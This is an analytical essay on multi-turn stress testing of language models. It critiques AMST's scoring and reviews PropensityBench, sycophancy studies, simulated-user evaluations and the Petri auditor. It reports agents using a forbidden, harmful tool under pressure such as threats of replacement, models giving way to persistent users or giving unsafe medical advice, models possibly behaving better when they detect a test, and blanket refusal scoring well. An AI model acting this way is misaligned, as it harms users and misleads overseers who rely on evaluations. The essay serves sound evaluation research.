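| Source of pressure | Implicit variation between tasks | Robustness tests on single prompts | Explicit combinations of stressors |
| Behavior over time | Not modeled | Not modeled | Cumulative drift |
| Measure of robustness | Aggregate scores | Aggregated indicators of trust | Variance, tails and drift |
| Analysis of failures | Snapshots | Isolated vulnerabilities | Gradual decline and sudden collapse |

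The table's entries on behavior over time are fair, but those on robustness are too dismissive, because both HELM and DecodingTrust include worst-case measures. The table also compares only what each method is designed to measure. Jamshidi and colleagues didn't run the same models through all three, so they haven't shown that AMST finds failures the others miss.

### Scoring a single reply

AMST looks for harmful advice by comparing each reply with 24 patterns, such as explicit support for an illegal act. The number of matches is the semantic ethical risk, $SER$. A separate score, $LTS$, measures toxic wording. Together they give the moral deviation score:

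$$MDS(y)=0.7\,SER(y)+0.3\,LTS(y).$$

Harmful advice gets more weight because a polite reply can still be dangerous.

The robustness index then adds credit for refusing:

$$RI(y)=\max\big(0,\;1-MDS(y)+RP(y)\big).$$

$RP$ stands for "refusal probability", but it measures the share of phrases on a list of stock refusals that appear in the reply. If the list had 20 phrases, a reply that said only "I cannot assist with that request" would match one and score 0.05. A longer refusal that used five of them would score 0.25 without being any safer.

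The paper's workplace example doesn't fit the formula. It has a deviation score of 0.09, a refusal score of 0.32 and a reported index of 0.91, but

$$1-0.09+0.32=1.23.$$

The reported value is exactly $1-0.09$, so the calculation may have left out the refusal term. Jamshidi and colleagues call the index bounded, but the formula sets only a lower bound.

Because refusing raises the index, a model that refused every request would score very well. Jamshidi and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that the spread of scores and the drift between rounds would expose such a model. But a model that gives the same refusal every time has no spread and no drift, so these measures would make it look perfectly stable. Testers could catch it by including harmless requests that a good model should answer.

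AMST's measure of reasoning is even cruder. It counts four expressions: "because", "therefore", "as a result" and "this implies". Jamshidi and colleagues warn that this count doesn't measure how deeply a model reasons. But they also report that replies with more than one such expression were more robust, and conclude that deliberate reasoning appears central to moral robustness. The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion, because longer replies have more room for these words and careful refusals usually include an explanation.

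### Scoring change between rounds

AMST measures *drift* as the distance between the risk vectors of consecutive replies:

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\big\lVert \mathbf m(y^{(t+1)})-\mathbf m(y^{(t)})\big\rVert_2.$$

The four-part version of the vector scores toxicity, harmful advice, refusal and reasoning from 0 to 1. A firm refusal might score $(0,0,1,0)$ and a harmful answer $(0,1,0,0)$. The distance between them is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, in either direction, so drift is the same whether the model goes from refusing to giving a harmful answer or the reverse.

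Adding drift over rounds makes this worse, because a sum of distances can never fall. If each round changes the reply by a similar amount, the total will grow roughly linearly even when the model alternates between good and bad answers. Jamshidi and colleagues report roughly linear growth and interpret it as accumulating moral decline. They use the same letter for total drift and for moral deviation at a given step, so it is unclear which their graph shows.

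AMST's drift measure is unsigned, so it can't show whether a model moved toward a better answer or a worse one, which matters a great deal in moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) applied the same social pressure to factual and moral judgments, sometimes toward a better answer and sometimes toward a worse one. The models kept some ability to tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but lost it entirely on moral ones.

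The overall robustness score has a similar fault. It adds the four parts of the vector into one number, $m(y)$, and then computes

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E[m(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[m(y)],\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

$\mathcal R$ is meant to reward good average behavior and penalize instability. But the paper defines $m(y)$ as a combined *risk* signal, so if a higher $\mathcal R$ is better, toxic and harmful replies improve the score. If a lower $\mathcal R$ is better, subtracting the variance rewards instability. $m(y)$ also includes refusal and reasoning in its sum, so the firm refusal and the harmful answer above both get $m(y)=1$.

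Even with the signs corrected, penalizing variance would be questionable, because a model that refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones will have more varied scores than one that treats every request alike.

### Results that contradict one another

Jamshidi and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. Their description of the data uses $N$, $k$ and $T$ for the numbers of base prompts, stressed versions and rounds, but doesn't give their values.

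Seven of the ten results tables print symbols such as $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ instead of numbers for the mean or standard deviation. These tables cover the decline under stress, the drift between rounds and the effect of coercive instructions, which are the results that matter most for the case against single-pass testing. The paper explains in one place that it uses the symbols for clarity and that the final tables provide the values.

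The other three tables do contain numbers.

| Average score | LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral deviation (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Ethical robustness under adversarial conditions (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Robustness after stress (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

LLaMA is the most robust model in the second row and the least robust in the third, where GPT-4o's score is double what it was in the second. Another passage, with no numbers, ranks GPT-4o first, LLaMA second and DeepSeek last. The paper doesn't explain why the rankings differ. They might come from different formulas or sets of prompts, but a company couldn't use these rankings to choose between LLaMA and GPT-4o.

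LLaMA's scores in the first two rows add up to exactly 1. If they describe the same replies, the formula for the robustness index implies that either there were no refusals or the calculation omitted them, as it seems to have done in the workplace example. DeepSeek's scores add up to 1.11, so omitted refusals explain them less well.

The 95% confidence intervals for robustness after stress are also too narrow. LLaMA's score has a standard error of 0.03 and a reported interval of 0.51 to 0.57, which is one standard error on each side. A 95% interval would normally be about twice as wide. GPT-4o's lead in that table is far too large for this to matter, but the mistake is another reason to distrust the paper's statistics.

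Two of the more dramatic findings don't follow even if the numbers are right. One is a "robustness cliff", a sudden collapse once stress passes some threshold. Part of the evidence is that replies with low scores before stress also had low scores afterward, while high scores stayed high, but this only shows that scores before stress predict scores after it. Showing a cliff would require raising stress in small steps and finding a sudden drop in robustness, and the table that should describe this decline contains only symbols. The other finding, that robustness jumps once models become capable enough, rests on three models ranked by capability without any measure of it.

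DeepSeek-v3's scores vary the most in every comparison of spread, which gives some support to the idea that evaluators should consider more than the mean.

### The missing controls

Jamshidi and colleagues included two sensible controls. They ran the base prompts without stressors, and they reordered the stressors to see whether the sequence mattered. They report no separate results for either. The section meant to answer their question about order instead discusses coercive instructions and differences between models. AMST can therefore be used to study order effects, but the paper doesn't demonstrate one.

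The results also omit several promised checks, including tests of how accurately the software detects harmful advice and refusals compared with human labels, and of whether the findings depend on the 0.7 weight in the deviation score.

Jamshidi and colleagues concede that setting the temperature to zero does not fully rule out chance. Repeating each unstressed conversation a few times would show how much drift occurs without added pressure.

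Jamshidi and colleagues say their replication package includes the prompts and the list of refusal phrases, which should let others recalculate the scores with corrected formulas. The paper clearly describes a real gap in HELM and DecodingTrust, but its published numbers don't establish how large the gap is. Salmani and Lewis's long conversations are better evidence that safety can decline, although they cover only two harmful requests.

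### Pressure in twelve steps

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test that applied pressure in steps, reported much fuller results. It gave AI agents a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. One tool was safe, and the other was forbidden, with an explicit warning about the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by using the forbidden one.

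Each agent had up to 12 turns with no added pressure. It then received up to 12 messages of increasing intensity, with up to 12 more turns after each. The senders became more senior, from automated systems to executives. The test ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. Pairing 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure made 5,874 tasks. The kinds of pressure included deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the agent.

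The table shows how often six of the 12 models used the forbidden tool. The last column is calculated from the no-pressure rate, on the assumption that the risk stays the same at all 13 levels, including the one without pressure.

| Model | No pressure | By the end of all levels | Expected at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
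| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally safe without pressure, but by the end Gemini had used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude. A test that stopped before the first message would have missed this difference.

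Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly weakens safety, since the average failure rate across all 12 models rose from 18.6% to 46.9%. But the final score counts a failure at any level, so part of the rise may come from models having more chances to fail. GPT-4o's rise is almost exactly what a constant risk at each level would produce. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded the constant-risk figure, which is good evidence that its risk rose in at least some scenarios. Early failures in the most vulnerable scenarios could hide a similar rise in risk in the other models.

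Many failures came immediately after a pressure message, including more than 90% of GPT-4o's. This suggests that the messages prompted them, though perhaps any message telling the agent to carry on would have done the same. Sending some agents 12 neutral reminders would distinguish between the two explanations. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests whether agents give misleading reports about their work, has a similar control. It pairs 477 tasks that apply pressure with versions that remove the pressure but keep the user's goal.

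Renaming the forbidden tool affected some agents more than pressure did. When Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, o4-mini's final rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A detail unrelated to stress can therefore make a model look safe or dangerous in a stress test.

### Pressure or mere repetition

AMST's stressors might work only because the user keeps asking. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models and 200 questions. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. In one condition, the user only repeated the claim. In the other 12, the user began with an appeal, such as a claim of authority or an expression of despair, and then made the claim in the same words.

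Models that hadn't endorsed the claim at first did so by the last reply in 15.0% of conversations with repetition alone, slightly more than with fallacious arguments (12.9%) or emotional language (13.2%). The kind of question mattered far more. Models gave way on 1.3% of easily checked facts, 29.7% of difficult logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices, which had no correct answer.

The added appeals resemble several of AMST's stressors, so AMST needs a condition in which the user repeats the request without such appeals. Otherwise a tester could mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of emotional distress. But Yang and colleagues mostly studied agreement with a user's claim, so their results may not carry over to harmful requests.

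The same study tests reasoning much better than counting the word "because" does. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on 19.2% of the difficult puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna on 12.5%. At the maximum reasoning setting, neither gave way on any. Most of the improvement probably came from being able to solve the puzzles, since models rarely abandoned answers they could reliably work out themselves. On personal choices, more reasoning made Claude less likely to endorse the user's preference but hardly changed GPT-5.6 Luna.

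Adding new kinds of pressure doesn't necessarily make a test harder. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged nine models that were judging text written by people or other models. The challenger expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In 13 of the 14 judging tasks, repeating the claim about the reviewers over ten turns changed more verdicts than cycling through all four tactics. AMST adds a new stressor each round, which could therefore weaken the effect of a strong one.

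*Jagged Judges* also measured how often verdicts changed without pressure, for example when the researchers repeated the question or added meaningless characters. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, which gives a baseline that AMST lacks. Under the milder scripted challenges, about 80% of verdicts stayed the same, and this share changed little after the second turn. When another model challenged the verdicts and adapted its arguments, the share kept falling and reached about 50% by the tenth turn.

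The study recorded whether each change made the verdict more or less accurate, which AMST's drift measure does not. Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under adaptive pressure. Pressure therefore usually made the judges less accurate. This doesn't show that they preferred bad arguments, because a judge that is initially right 60% of the time and reverses its verdicts at random will also make more harmful changes than helpful ones.

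The absolute rates depend on which items the researchers choose. *Jagged Judges* used mostly borderline cases. On a more typical sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models but kept only scenes on which an initial group of 11 models had disagreed. This selection makes it easier to tell models apart, but the failure rates don't measure how often models give way in ordinary conversations.

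## Choosing between single-pass, multi-turn and stress-based tests

Evaluators can test how a model behaves in conversation using five basic designs, which differ in who writes the messages around the model's replies. They can send separate prompts, put a fixed history before one final message, script the user's messages while the model writes its own replies, have another model play the user, or ask people to talk to the model. They can add pressure in steps to any of the five, so a stress-based test has the weaknesses of the design it uses.

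| Design | What stays the same for every model | What it can estimate | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | The whole context | The failure rate of first replies | One reply per item | Misses everything after the first reply |
| Fixed history | The whole context, including earlier replies | The failure rate at one chosen point, given that history | One reply per item, plus the work of collecting dialogues | The history may contain replies the tested model would never have given |
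| Scripted user turns, live replies | The user's messages | The hazard at each turn, and recovery, under one line of questioning | One reply per turn | The script can stop fitting the conversation, and the user can't react |
| Simulated user | The user model and its instructions | Failure rates over conversations with that simulated user | One reply and one user message per turn | The simulated user may not behave like a person, and each model faces different messages |
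| Human testers | The task and the pool of people | Failure rates with people like the testers | Wages for every conversation | Samples are small, and testers differ in skill and patience |

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) scripts the user's side of 500 three-turn conversations. The user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. Two follow-ups pursue the same aim in different words, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Eight models received the same messages in the same order, and each model's own replies stayed in its context. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on. A single-pass test would have covered only the first replies, of which 26.4% were unsafe. The figure rose to 63.0% for second replies and then fell to 53.1% for third ones.

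### The same words or the same user

Ideally, a tester would compare two models by giving them identical tests. A fixed conversation history does this, because every model reads the same words. A simulated user responds to every model in the same way, but its words can differ because they depend on what the model says.

Suppose two models face a simulated user who wants instructions for something dangerous. One model refuses outright, so the user invents a credential and then a family emergency. The other gives a vague answer, so the user asks for more detail. If both fail at the fourth turn, they get the same score, although the model that refused withstood much stronger pressure. The score is a reasonable measure of how each model handles such a user, but a poor measure of how much pressure each can take.

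Fixed histories avoid this problem, but they can be tailored to the model used to create them. When Cao and colleagues built the dialogues for SafeDialBench, annotators adapted their messages to a model's replies and stopped when the dialogue was long enough or the attack had clearly worked or failed. When other models are tested on these dialogues, one with different weaknesses may look safer than it is, and one that would have refused at the second turn may have to continue from a concession it never made.

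The effect of the borrowed replies depends on the task. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary requests that made sense without the earlier conversation. When they filled the history with a weaker model's replies, the scores changed but the ranking of models usually stayed the same.

Scripting only the user's side is a compromise, but the script can't adjust when the model takes the conversation in a new direction. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded answer such as "that one" may mean nothing if the new model has asked a different question. A script also doesn't give every model exactly the same conversation. In Jamil and Schmitt's study, each model's own first reply stayed in its history, and they note that giving all the models the same safe first reply would better isolate the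 effect of the follow-ups.

The choice of simulated user can also bias a comparison. Because Salmani and Lewis had each model play the attacker against itself, a difference between Gemma and Llama could come from either the attacker or the model under attack. This matters little for their goal of measuring how safety changes with conversation length, but it makes their results a weak basis for ranking the three models.

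### How well simulated users match real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, hired 451 people to play customers in $\tau$-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline and a shop. They also ran the same 165 tasks and the same agent (GPT-5.2) with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some.

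The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. When playing a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29%. Simulated users tended to volunteer every detail at once, and they more often politely tried another approach where a person would have complained. On a 0–100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had differed from simulated users, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

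An agent's score can also change when only the simulated user changes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent in $\tau$-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If different models played the customers for two agents, a published five-point gap between the agents is weak evidence that one is better.

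Seshadri and colleagues then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with participants in the United States, which is fairly close, but the errors on particular groups of tasks were much larger. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks that had never succeeded with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because the same five simulated runs were apparently used both to sort the tasks and to score them, and a task can fail all five partly through bad luck.

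The simulated users represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between simulated and human success rates was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7.

Simulated users are more promising for testers who only want to compare models. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for math tutoring or for writing documents. They compared people's ratings with ratings of simulated conversations using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a plain simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of a real user's knowledge, preferences or writing habits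 raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70, for less than 3% of the cost of the human study. However, the profiles came from the real users' conversations, which had to be collected first.

The human conversations cost about $10,000 in total, or $11 each. Their results were also noisy. In 34 cases, two people took the same math problem to the same model, and in 12 of those only one person ended with the right answer. A test with a handful of people may therefore rank two models wrongly, even though the testers behave realistically.

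All of this evidence comes from customers, students and writers who wanted help. It doesn't show how closely a simulated attacker resembles a real one, which is what a safety tester most needs to know. Sheoran and Hao also found that simulated attackers sometimes refuse to attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That seems sensible for safety tests too, though a small set could easily miss rare failures.

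### Judging a long transcript

Judge models can do well when the conversation is short and the rule is clear. In *TAF-MED*, GPT-4o labeled all 12,000 replies, and two physicians labeled the replies in a random sample of 400 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' final verdicts on 94.3% of those replies. It found an unsafe reply in fewer of the sampled conversations than the physicians did (66.0% versus 70.5%), but it ranked the models almost exactly as they did.

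Faults that involve more than one turn are harder to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge model with human reviewers on transcripts from a working food-ordering agent. In one batch, the judge found two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers had confirmed. In another, the automatic check flagged none of 100 rounds, though reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge reliably caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but missed ones that depended on earlier turns, such as errors about what was in the customer's cart. This was partly because its scoring instructions had no category for keeping track of an order or recovering from a mistake. With better instructions, it might catch many more.

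Judges make errors in both directions, so a tester can't correct for them by assuming they are too lenient. *CompliBench* (2026) found that judges tended to penalize turns that followed the rules and to overlook real violations. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), some judges missed subtle violations that the researchers had inserted into multi-turn transcripts, while others flagged transcripts from which the violation had been removed. More expensive judges weren't always better, and *CompliBench* reports that a small model trained for the task matched or beat the leading models.

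People also struggle with long transcripts. For *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, clinicians labeled every turn of a set of conversations. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03), compared with 0.64 on the final turns of the same conversations. The researchers therefore withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis. They still report lower scores on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones (0.685 against 0.742), but decline to attribute the difference to conversation because the tasks and scoring standards also differed.

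Results also depend on whether a test scores task completion or the quality of the dialogue. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools during a dialogue, a judge model agreed reasonably well with people on task completion (a kappa of 0.68) and less well on dialogue quality (0.53). The two scores ranked the agents very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23, so an agent can be pleasant to deal with and still fail to do what the user asked. Software checks of the outcome can also differ from users' judgments. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the cases that $\tau$-bench's automatic check recorded as failures.

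Changing the judge usually affects failure rates more than rankings. Huang and colleagues had three judges score the same replies to opening messages. Any two judges ranked the models almost identically (correlations of at least 0.96), but GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Failure rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, as the audit of the payment benchmark also showed. Rankings may not agree as closely on long transcripts, where judges can miss whole categories of fault.

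### Petri, an automated auditor

Anthropic's Petri automates most of this work. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes it, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The tester writes a seed instruction, for example to find out whether the target flatters users. The auditor then invents a situation and simulates everything in it except the target, including the user and the output of any software tools. It reads each reply before deciding what to do next, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. When the conversation ends, a third model (the judge) scores the transcript for the behavior being tested.

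*AuditBench* (2026) ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times on each target, for up to 15 turns, which gave about 318 transcripts per model. The judge ranked these by how strange or worrying they were, and another AI system investigated the top 50. This suits Petri's original purpose of finding problems for somebody to look into, but transcripts selected this way can't show how often a model misbehaves.

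Petri can be adapted for measurement, with some loss. Its rollback feature lets the auditor retry, so a failure may come from the fifth attempt, which makes a failure rate hard to interpret. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore disabled rollbacks and capped each audit at 30 auditor turns. It also had to discard 32 of the 181 seeds in Petri 2.0, some because they didn't work without rollbacks.

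*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested whether Petri's scores are good enough to compare models. It looked most closely at "concerning", one of Petri's 38 default scores. With reliable combinations of auditor and judge, this score almost perfectly separated ordinary models from versions with their refusals removed, and ten repeat runs were enough for a stable result. But that difference is large, and two well-behaved commercial models would be much harder to tell apart. According to the paper, Petri's developers found that absolute scores were unstable across the default seeds while relative scores remained informative. They also found that a weaker auditor detects less, so a low score may only mean that the auditor wasn't good enough.

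Unequal tests are a bigger problem with Petri than with an ordinary simulated user, because Petri's auditor writes the whole scenario as well as the user's words. The target may also detect that an artificial scenario is a test, and it may then behave better than it would with real users.

### Do single-pass scores put models in the right order?

A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which will do better in conversation, not exactly how often each will fail. If the model that does better on separate prompts also does better in conversation, a single-pass test is enough, and the buyer doesn't need simulated users or long transcripts. This is the best argument for single-pass tests, and it can be checked by comparing how single-pass and multi-turn tests rank the same models.

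Lee and colleagues' 2022 study of people working with language models gave an early reason for doubt, but it compared only four models, all now obsolete. Several newer studies report both kinds of score for the same models, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the two orders agree. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of $-1$ means that the order is reversed.

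Take the eight models in *TAF-MED*. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 held the first four places in that order, whether one counts unsafe first replies or conversations with any unsafe reply. Among the rest, DeepSeek v4 Pro dropped one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro two, while GPT-5.4 Mini rose two and Llama 4 Maverick one. The squared differences add up to 10, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times10}{8\times63}=0.88.$$

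The first reply counts toward both scores, which could inflate the agreement, but ranking the models by their third replies alone gives the same result.

The table adds the comparison in *TurnWise*, in which models answered the same requests alone and after a fixed history. It also adds the two studies mentioned earlier with correlations of 0.73, one by Huang and colleagues and the other *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*. The last row covers the nine reasoning models that had to defend their correct answers against repeated challenges. Their conversational score is how many of the 700 questions each model answered correctly without ever abandoning its answer.

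| Source | Models | Single-pass score | Conversational score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 10 | Quality of answers to single requests | Quality of answers to the same requests after a fixed history | 0.98 |
| Jamil and Schmitt | 8 | Unsafe first replies | Any unsafe reply in three scripted turns | 0.88 |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 | Rule violations after opening messages | Rule violations after a fixed history | 0.73 |
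| *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* | 13 | Safety on single-turn items | Safety over four scripted turns | 0.73 |
| The study of nine reasoning models | 9 | Correct first answers | Correct answers never abandoned | −0.35 |

The first four rows are good evidence for using single-pass tests to make a coarse choice. A buyer who relied on these tests would have avoided most of the worst models. In the first three studies, the model with the best single-pass score was also the best in conversation. The correlations may be a little too low, because chance differences between small samples also change the rankings. The study of adolescent safety, for example, had only 100 conversations per model.

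But the defense is much weaker for models with similar scores, which are what a buyer's shortlist usually contains and the kind of choice for which somebody would consult a benchmark. Nine of Huang and colleagues' 15 models broke between 25% and 45% of the relevant rules after opening messages. Among those nine, the correlation between the opening-message and conversational rankings is only 0.17, though nine models are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the overall agreement therefore comes from the very good and very bad models, which a buyer could have told apart anyway.

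The near-perfect correlation in *TurnWise* is also due in large part to how similar its two tests are. They use the same final requests and the same judge, and the earlier turns contain nothing the model needs. Graf and colleagues also ran a comparison that controls for general ability, in which a judge chose between a model's answer after a conversation and the same model's answer to the request alone. For nine of the ten models, the answer after a conversation lost more often than it won. Models' results on this comparison correlated only weakly with their single-request scores ($\rho=0.39$). GPT-5 Chat had the highest single-request score but tied for sixth on this comparison.

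The single-pass ranking of the reasoning models would not have predicted their conversational ranking even without Claude 4.5, which gave way most often, since the correlation among the other eight is $-0.07$. The models' first scores were close together, so the challenges could easily reorder them. Single-pass tests seem to predict conversational rankings best when the conversation tests more of the same ability, and worst when it tests something different, such as whether a model will stand by a correct answer.

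A single-pass test can rank models correctly without showing how often they fail later in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar failure rates on first replies in *TAF-MED*, 20.0% and 20.4%, but by the third reply the rates were 34.6% and 56.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second both on first replies and on whole conversations, but a hospital that saw only its 16.2% failure rate on first replies might not expect 49.0% of conversations to contain unsafe advice.

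A test that stops at the first reply can also make a model seem less helpful than it is. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users made requests that seemed risky, then explained that their purpose was harmless. The models became much more useful after the explanation and only slightly more harmful. Their ranking also differed substantially between the single-turn and multi-turn conditions.

Leading laboratories now report both single-turn and multi-turn safety results, as Anthropic did in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1. The results are hard to compare between companies, partly because some, such as OpenAI's for long conversations, lack absolute failure rates. Even complete figures from two laboratories wouldn't be directly comparable unless the simulated or scripted users were equally persistent and the judges equally strict.

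### How to spend 10,000 replies

Suppose a tester can collect 10,000 replies from a model, either from 10,000 separate prompts or from 500 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations would give less information about the average failure rate, because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

In *TAF-MED*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe advice in 16.2% of first replies, 40.4% of second replies and 21.4% of third replies. If these failures had been independent, 61% of its conversations would have contained at least one. Only 49% did, because the failures were concentrated in fewer conversations.

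Let $m$ be the number of turns in each conversation and $r$ the correlation between failures at any two turns of the same conversation. If there are $k$ conversations, the effective number of independent replies is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $r=0$, all 10,000 replies are independent observations. With $r=1$, every reply in a conversation has the same outcome, so the tester has only 500 independent observations. The table assumes an average failure rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3. It also shows the chance of missing a dangerous topic that comes up in one in 1,000 opening messages.

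| How the tester spends 10,000 replies | Effective number of replies | 95% margin of error | Chance of never meeting the rare topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate prompts | 10,000 | ±0.4 points | Under 0.01% |
| 2,000 conversations of 5 turns | 4,545 | ±0.6 points | 14% |
| 500 conversations of 20 turns | 1,493 | ±1.1 points | 61% |

Losing coverage is more serious than losing precision. A margin of about one point is good enough for most purposes, but a test that will probably never include a dangerous topic can't reveal failures on it. However, the 500 conversations, unlike the 10,000 prompts, provide 500 observations of the 20th reply, enough to estimate a 5% failure rate at that turn to within about two points.

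A single correlation is a simplification, since neighboring turns are probably more alike than distant ones. The tester can avoid choosing a value by treating each conversation as one unit when calculating the margin of error. Jamil and Schmitt did something similar by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, keeping all three turns and all eight models together, to see how much their results varied.

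The conversations also cost more than separate prompts that produce the same number of replies, because the model has to reread the history at every turn. If each user message has 50 tokens and each reply 250, the model reads 58,000 tokens over a 20-turn conversation, compared with 1,000 for 20 separate prompts. Providers may charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but a simulated user and a judge that reads the whole transcript would add to the cost.

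Salmani and Lewis's long conversations are an extreme case of choosing depth over coverage, since all of the roughly 765,000 replies followed from two opening requests. Another thousand conversations about the same requests would add almost no evidence about how models behave on other subjects.

A tester who can collect 10,000 replies could instead use half for separate prompts and half for 500 ten-turn conversations. The separate prompts would cover many subjects and show which ones lead to failures in the first reply. Some of the conversations could then focus on those subjects, as long as the tester gives them less weight when estimating an overall failure rate. The rest should start from randomly chosen prompts, including ones the model handled well, because 61.4% of the conversations in *TAF-MED* that began with a safe reply later contained an unsafe one.
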